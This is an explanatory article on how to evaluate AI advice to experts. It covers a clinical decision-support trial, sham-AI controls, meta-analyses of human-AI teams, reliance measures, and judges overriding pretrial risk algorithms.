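Failures were slightly more common with the tool before adjustment, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, meaning lower odds of failure with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have more failures for other reasons, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. Adjusting is sensible, but the result calls for caution because it changed direction after adjustment.

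Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% refers to the adjusted odds of failure, but the number of failures was higher with the tool.

Ratings of the notes improved again. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. But several more specific measures did not improve. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 42% received the right antibiotic treatment (including no antibiotic when none was needed) with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Clinicians with the tool also did not diagnose or start treating high blood pressure more often. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have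 missed real improvements.

The reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. The odds ratio for hospitalisation or death was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out a large increase in these rare events. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

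Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28% of cases. Presumably many clinicians followed only part of good advice when they should have followed all of it.

Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool before the trial, which began in the same clinics four days after the first study ended. Clinicians who had spent 11 weeks learning to avoid red alerts would probably have kept some of those habits when assigned to work without the tool. That would make the tool look less useful than it is.

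### How errors can fall while outcomes stay the same

The first study's raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed in only about 2% of the trial's patients. Most such errors therefore cannot have led to a recorded failure. Many illnesses in primary care, such as colds and mild stomach infections, clear up whether or not the treatment was right. A child given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually be well within two weeks.

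The effect on outcomes depends on how much an error raises the risk of failure:

$$\text{failures avoided} = \text{errors avoided} \times (\text{risk with an error} - \text{risk without one})$$

Suppose 1,000 patients visit clinicians who do not have the tool, 570 visits contain a treatment error, and 20 end in failure. If the tool prevents typical errors, its effect on outcomes is largest when all 20 failures follow an error. The risk of failure is then 3.5% after an error and zero otherwise. If the tool prevents 72 errors, as the first study implies, it prevents about 2.5 failures, a reduction of roughly 13%. The trial's interval easily includes an effect of that size, and the trial was far too small to detect it reliably. The true effect would be smaller if many failures have other causes, or larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors.

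Fourteen days is also too short to see some benefits. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, takes years to do damage. If the two-year-old's anaemia had gone unnoticed, the child would probably have stopped vomiting anyway, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

Patients' behaviour can even be a misleading guide to the quality of their care. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have been satisfied because they got a drug they did not need.

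Another, less favourable explanation is that raters see improvements in the notes that never reach the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers, who have less training than physicians, wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient, provided the actual care and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

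The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not significant. Revised plans omitted needed medicines slightly less often but included more useless tests.

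For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written records alone. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a reduction of under 4 points, which was again not significant. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure. But the difference between the two groups' ratings makes it risky to treat better ratings of notes as proof of better care. It does not show that Penda's ratings were wrong, because the tool, the health workers and the patients were all different.

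### Safe and useful, or no benefit shown

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the trial favourably in its title. In the article, Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, calls the result "reassuring but also sobering" because better decisions are hard to turn into measurable benefits for patients. His colleague Alastair Denniston adds that when many patients need little treatment, even much better reasoning may barely change outcomes.

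Clinicians can also describe individual cases that a 14-day average doesn't show. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are rarely wrong.

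The clinical reference service epocrates gives the less favourable reading: "Patient outcomes didn't budge". That fairly describes the percentages, but the confidence interval is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher who was not involved in the trial, warns that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, so its results are no reason to dismiss his concern.

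The missing proof of benefit matters more if the tool is expensive. The language model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with the tool, although the researchers made that comparison only after the trial. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the first study had largely disappeared. A network like Penda already has electronic records and staff to coach clinicians, so it would spend little to catch an occasional heart defect. A health ministry that would have to pay for the computers, software and coaching as well has a stronger reason to wait for evidence that patients benefit.

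## How to test whether a second opinion helped

Penda's trial compared clinicians who saw alerts with clinicians who did not. That comparison can show whether the software helps overall, but not why. An alert might give the clinician the right answer, point to a case that needs attention, or just prompt a second look, which a reminder could do much more cheaply than an AI. Separating these explanations requires more comparison groups.

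### What each comparison group rules out

In this invented example, an expert makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements. One model flags 150 of her answers that it predicts are wrong, and another model answers every question itself.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | 800 |
| Expert reconsiders 150 randomly flagged cases, without advice | 803 |
| Expert reconsiders the 150 cases the model flagged, without advice | 815 |
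| Expert reconsiders the same 150 cases and sees the machine's answers | 838 |
| Machine alone | 845 |

If a study compared only the expert working alone with the expert who sees the machine's answers, all 38 extra correct judgements would seem to come from those answers. But the group with random flags shows that 3 of them come from a second look at any case, and the group with the model's flags but no advice shows that another 12 come from choosing the right cases. That leaves 23 for the machine's answers. The machine alone still does better than any group with an expert.

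Few studies of AI advice include people who reconsider their judgements without it. The Auckland experiment came close, since its comparison group had the same extra time and a search engine.

If a system flags a judgement whenever the machine disagrees with it, and only two answers are possible, the flag reveals the machine's answer, so researchers can't easily test flags without advice. They can get around this by mixing in random flags and telling participants that some flags are random.

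The comparison group should also work under normal conditions and on the same cases. The Prolific experiment didn't meet the first condition because it gave its control group a weaker chatbot, and ForecastBench doesn't meet the second because it compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024.

### Sham AI

Medical researchers have begun to use a sham AI as a control, much as drug trials use a placebo pill. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for a trial at 25 Chinese hospitals. The software looks for aneurysms, weak spots where an artery bulges, on head scans. A radiologist first marks any aneurysms, and the software then shows only the suspicious spots the radiologist did not mark.

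In a trial of AI suggestions for radiologists looking for aneurysms, the suggestions come from a sham model for a random half of the patients. In earlier tests, the real model detected 93% of patients with aneurysms and the sham model 2%, but both raised false alarms for about a fifth of patients without aneurysms. Radiologists therefore get prompts to look again in both groups, and they can't easily tell which model they are using.

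A sham AI that misleads radiologists would make the real AI look better than it is. Shi and colleagues tested their sham on 28 radiologists and concluded that it lowered neither sensitivity nor specificity by as much as five percentage points. But they expect the real AI to raise sensitivity by only 10 points, from 65% to 75%, so a loss of just under five points would account for almost half of that difference.

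Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared a real detection system with a sham in a trial reported in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*. An observer watched for alerts on a separate screen and reported them to the endoscopist, who did not know whether the system was real. Endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 34% of 484 patients with the real system and 28% of 478 with the sham (odds ratio 1.36, 95% interval 1.03 to 1.79). Both groups had an observer, so extra care under observation can't explain the difference.

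### Two pooled analyses

For their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 effect sizes. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

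with a correction for small samples. Compared with people alone, people with AI did better by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, the combination did worse.

| Combination compared with the better of the two | *g* | 95% interval |
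|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Most judgements that a flagging system checks are choices between fixed options, and combining people and AI lowered performance on such tasks on average. The combination did better at creating content, and although that gain could be due to chance, it differs significantly from the loss for choices. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these averages are weak evidence about independent tie-breakers.

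Comparing the combination with the better of the two also slightly understates the benefit of combining them. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance, and the combination has to beat that score.

Most of the AI in these experiments predated today's language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without outlying experiments, the deficit was 0.20 and still significant.

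Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured how well the AI performed alone. The other 397 could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.

People gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were, and when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, which was not the case in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

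The AI agents may have made mistakes, although a second model that checked the extracted numbers for 30 papers found none. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so few of its models can have been as capable as the best ones of late 2026. If AI's lead over people has since grown, the 2024 split suggests that combinations in which people have the final say will fall further behind AI alone.

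### Scoring the flags

A flagging system also needs a score for the flags themselves. In the invented example, 200 of the expert's 1,000 first answers were wrong. Suppose 90 of the 150 flags fell on wrong answers and 60 on right ones. After seeing the machine's answers, she corrected 50 of the 90 wrong answers and changed 12 of the 60 right ones to wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
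| Share of errors caught | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| Net corrections | 50 − 12 | 38 |
| Reviews per net correction | 150 / 38 | 3.9 |

The share of errors caught limits what review can achieve, because errors that aren't flagged, 110 of them here, are never reviewed. A system can catch 100% of errors by flagging everything, so this share means little without the share of false alarms. Both figures would be the same if the expert ignored every flag, so neither shows whether the flags helped. Net corrections measure the flags' effect on the answers.

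Suppose reviewers fix a share *f* of the wrong answers they review and spoil a share *s* of the right ones. Reviews then improve accuracy only if

$$\text{share of flags that fall on errors} > \frac{s}{s+f}$$

In the example, *f* is 56% and *s* is 20%, so more than about 26% of flagged judgements have to be errors. In German breast screening, only about one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, but a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary recall. When the harms differ this much, net corrections should be weighted towards the worse error.

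For probability forecasts, the equivalent of net corrections is the total improvement in the Brier score on the flagged questions:

$$\text{improvement} = \sum_{\text{flagged}} \left[(\text{first forecast} - o)^2 - (\text{final forecast} - o)^2\right]$$

where *o* is the outcome (1 or 0).

### Measuring reliance

If net corrections are disappointing, the next step is to find out how the expert uses the advice. Researchers do not agree on how to measure this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, but the definitions varied and 20 of the studies had novices as participants.

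The simplest approach is to classify each disagreement by what the person does next.

| First answer | Machine's answer | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Error corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Bad advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, applied this to six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Participants made diagnoses from knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy videos, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. When the AI's advice differed from their answer, they switched to it in 28% of cases. Pooled accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.1), although the paper's abstract gives the rise as 2 points.

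Cabitza and colleagues also report that appropriate reliance was only 28%, which they consider poor. But their measure makes a low score almost inevitable. When the professional and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the professional becomes more confident. If each is right 80% of the time, independently, they are both right in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%. A professional who resolved every disagreement correctly but never became more confident would score about 32%.

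The experiments also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice. Accuracy rose even in two experiments where the AI was less accurate than the average participant, which Cabitza and colleagues call a "spur effect". The AI may have prompted people to think harder, or it may have been right on cases they got wrong, but a second look without AI might have helped as much.

Counting disagreements is also flawed because even an ideal decision-maker will sometimes accept wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead compare people's performance with the best anyone could achieve with the same information, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

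Suppose an expert and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 60 of them the image is clear, and the AI is right 80% of the time. In the other 40 the image is blurred, and the expert is right 70% of the time.

| How the disagreements are settled | AI answers accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept the AI's answer | 100 | 60 |
| Accept it on clear images only (the best possible rule) | 60 | 76 |
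| Best possible rule for someone who accepts 50 | 50 | 70 |
| What the expert does: accepts 40 on clear images and 10 on blurred ones | 50 | 60 |

Even someone following the best possible rule accepts 12 wrong answers on clear images and rejects 12 right ones on blurred images. A simple count would include these as 24 failures of reliance, although nobody could have avoided them.

The expert gets 16 fewer answers right than the best possible rule would. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into two parts:

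$$\text{total loss} = \underbrace{(76-70)}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{(70-60)}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

She loses 6 answers by accepting the AI's answer too rarely (the reliance loss) and 10 by accepting it on the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). Telling her how accurate the AI is might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, she needs help recognising the cases where the AI tends to fail.

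Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, in which AI explanations had not improved people's answers. The original researchers suspected over-reliance. People had indeed accepted the AI's answers too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and far less than accepting them on the wrong questions did.

In the fake hotel review experiment, the best possible rule would have done only slightly better than the AI alone. A failure to find complementarity there is weak evidence about how well people use advice, because there was hardly anything to gain. Researchers can calculate this limit from people's unaided answers and the AI's answers before they test any advice.

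The best possible rule is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. Researchers can treat the recorded outcomes as known in advance, which shows what a rule could achieve with perfect hindsight, or they can group similar cases, which probably underestimates what the best rule could achieve. Guo and colleagues used the first method for their main results and reached the same conclusions with the second.

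### When the decision hides the outcome

All of these measures depend on knowing which answers were right. A central bank's rate decision becomes known whatever an analyst forecasts, but some decisions determine whether anyone learns the outcome. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether that person commits a new crime or misses a hearing, but it can't find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Comparing only released defendants would be misleading, because judges choose whom to release.

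Random assignment solves part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released defendants without a deposit or required cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), says this was apparently the first real-world randomised trial of such scores.

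Here is an invented example of how the method works, with 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit, later offended | 140 | 130 |
| No deposit, did not offend | 610 | 600 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 270 |

The court can see that the judge with the score made 10 fewer mistaken releases, but not how many defendants had to pay bail unnecessarily. Because the groups are random, about the same number of defendants in each would have stayed out of trouble if released without a deposit. With the score, 10 fewer of these people were released that way, so 10 more must have had to pay bail. The score therefore prevented 10 mistaken releases and caused 10 unnecessary demands for bail, although nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

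In the real trial, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, but the error rate did not change significantly. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for that difference, because the recommendation would have released some people whom the judge did not release.

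In the same study, the best rule for deciding when to show the judge the recommendation was to show it only for defendants with several signs of high risk. This rule reduced the error rate by about one percentage point. These results come from interim data, so they may change.

### Judges who override an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. All the judges saw an algorithm's recommendation, and they overrode it in 18% of cases. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, though not as part of a randomised trial, and some judges released more people than others.

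Suppose some judges release 80% of low-scoring defendants and 14% of those released offend or miss a hearing, while other judges release 90% and 16% do. Extending this trend in a straight line to a 100% release rate gives 18%, an estimate for all low-scoring defendants, including those whom judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used estimates of this kind to work out how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge, so a lenient judge did not look worse just for releasing more people.

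Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of information it lacked, such as mental health problems and financial resources, and fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

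These results depend on estimates of how many detained defendants would have offended or missed a hearing if released. Without those estimates, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The two studies seem to conflict, since the judge in Dane County did better than the score and most judges in the other city did worse than the algorithm. This may be because the studies measured different things. The Dane County score did worse mainly because its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so they compared only how well each ranked defendants by risk. The tools and courts also differed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest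 effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

A flagging system can hide outcomes in the same way if experts check only the flagged cases. An organisation can estimate how many errors the system misses by also checking a random sample of unflagged cases.

### How many cases a test needs

Rare outcomes require very large trials. Suppose treatment fails for 2.2% of patients with a tool and 2.0% without it, the unadjusted rates in Penda's trial. For a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

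$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. With *p*₁ = 0.022 and *p*₂ = 0.020, that is about 80,700 people per group. Penda's trial had about 4,700. With that many, a trial could reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to about 1.3%, but not much less.

Assigning clinicians instead of patients to the two groups further raises the number of patients needed, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees 91 patients and the correlation between those patients' results is 0.01, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, to about 153,000 per group.

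The number of patients who count towards a trial's main comparison can also be much smaller than the number enrolled. Shi and colleagues plan to enrol 6,450 patients, but only about 12% are expected to have an aneurysm. After allowing for dropouts, the comparison of how many aneurysms radiologists find will depend on about 370 patients in each group.

Forecasting tests can be smaller because two forecasts of the same question can be compared directly. A test then needs about 7.85 × (*SD*/gain)² questions, where *SD* is the standard deviation, across questions, of the change in Brier score. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts that typically differ by 15 points improves the Brier score by 0.0056, and detecting that gain takes about 900 questions if *SD* is 0.06. If the forecasts differ by only 5 points, the gain falls to a ninth and *SD* to about a third, so the test needs about nine times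 as many questions. Several questions about the same event provide less evidence than the same number about separate events.

Researchers also need fewer cases if they randomly choose which flags to show. The system runs on every case but shows only half of its flags, and the researchers compare final answers between flagged cases where the flag was shown and those where it was hidden. In the invented example, the expert was right on 40% of flagged cases at first and on 65% after review. Detecting that difference takes about 57 flagged cases per group, or 380 cases per group including unflagged ones. Comparing accuracy on all cases, 80.0% against 83.8%, would take about 1,600 per group, because the unflagged cases add noise but no information about the flags.

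If experts learn from the flags they see and avoid similar mistakes on other cases, their judgements would improve in both halves, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Assigning whole experts or clinics at random reduces this problem but requires more experts or clinics.
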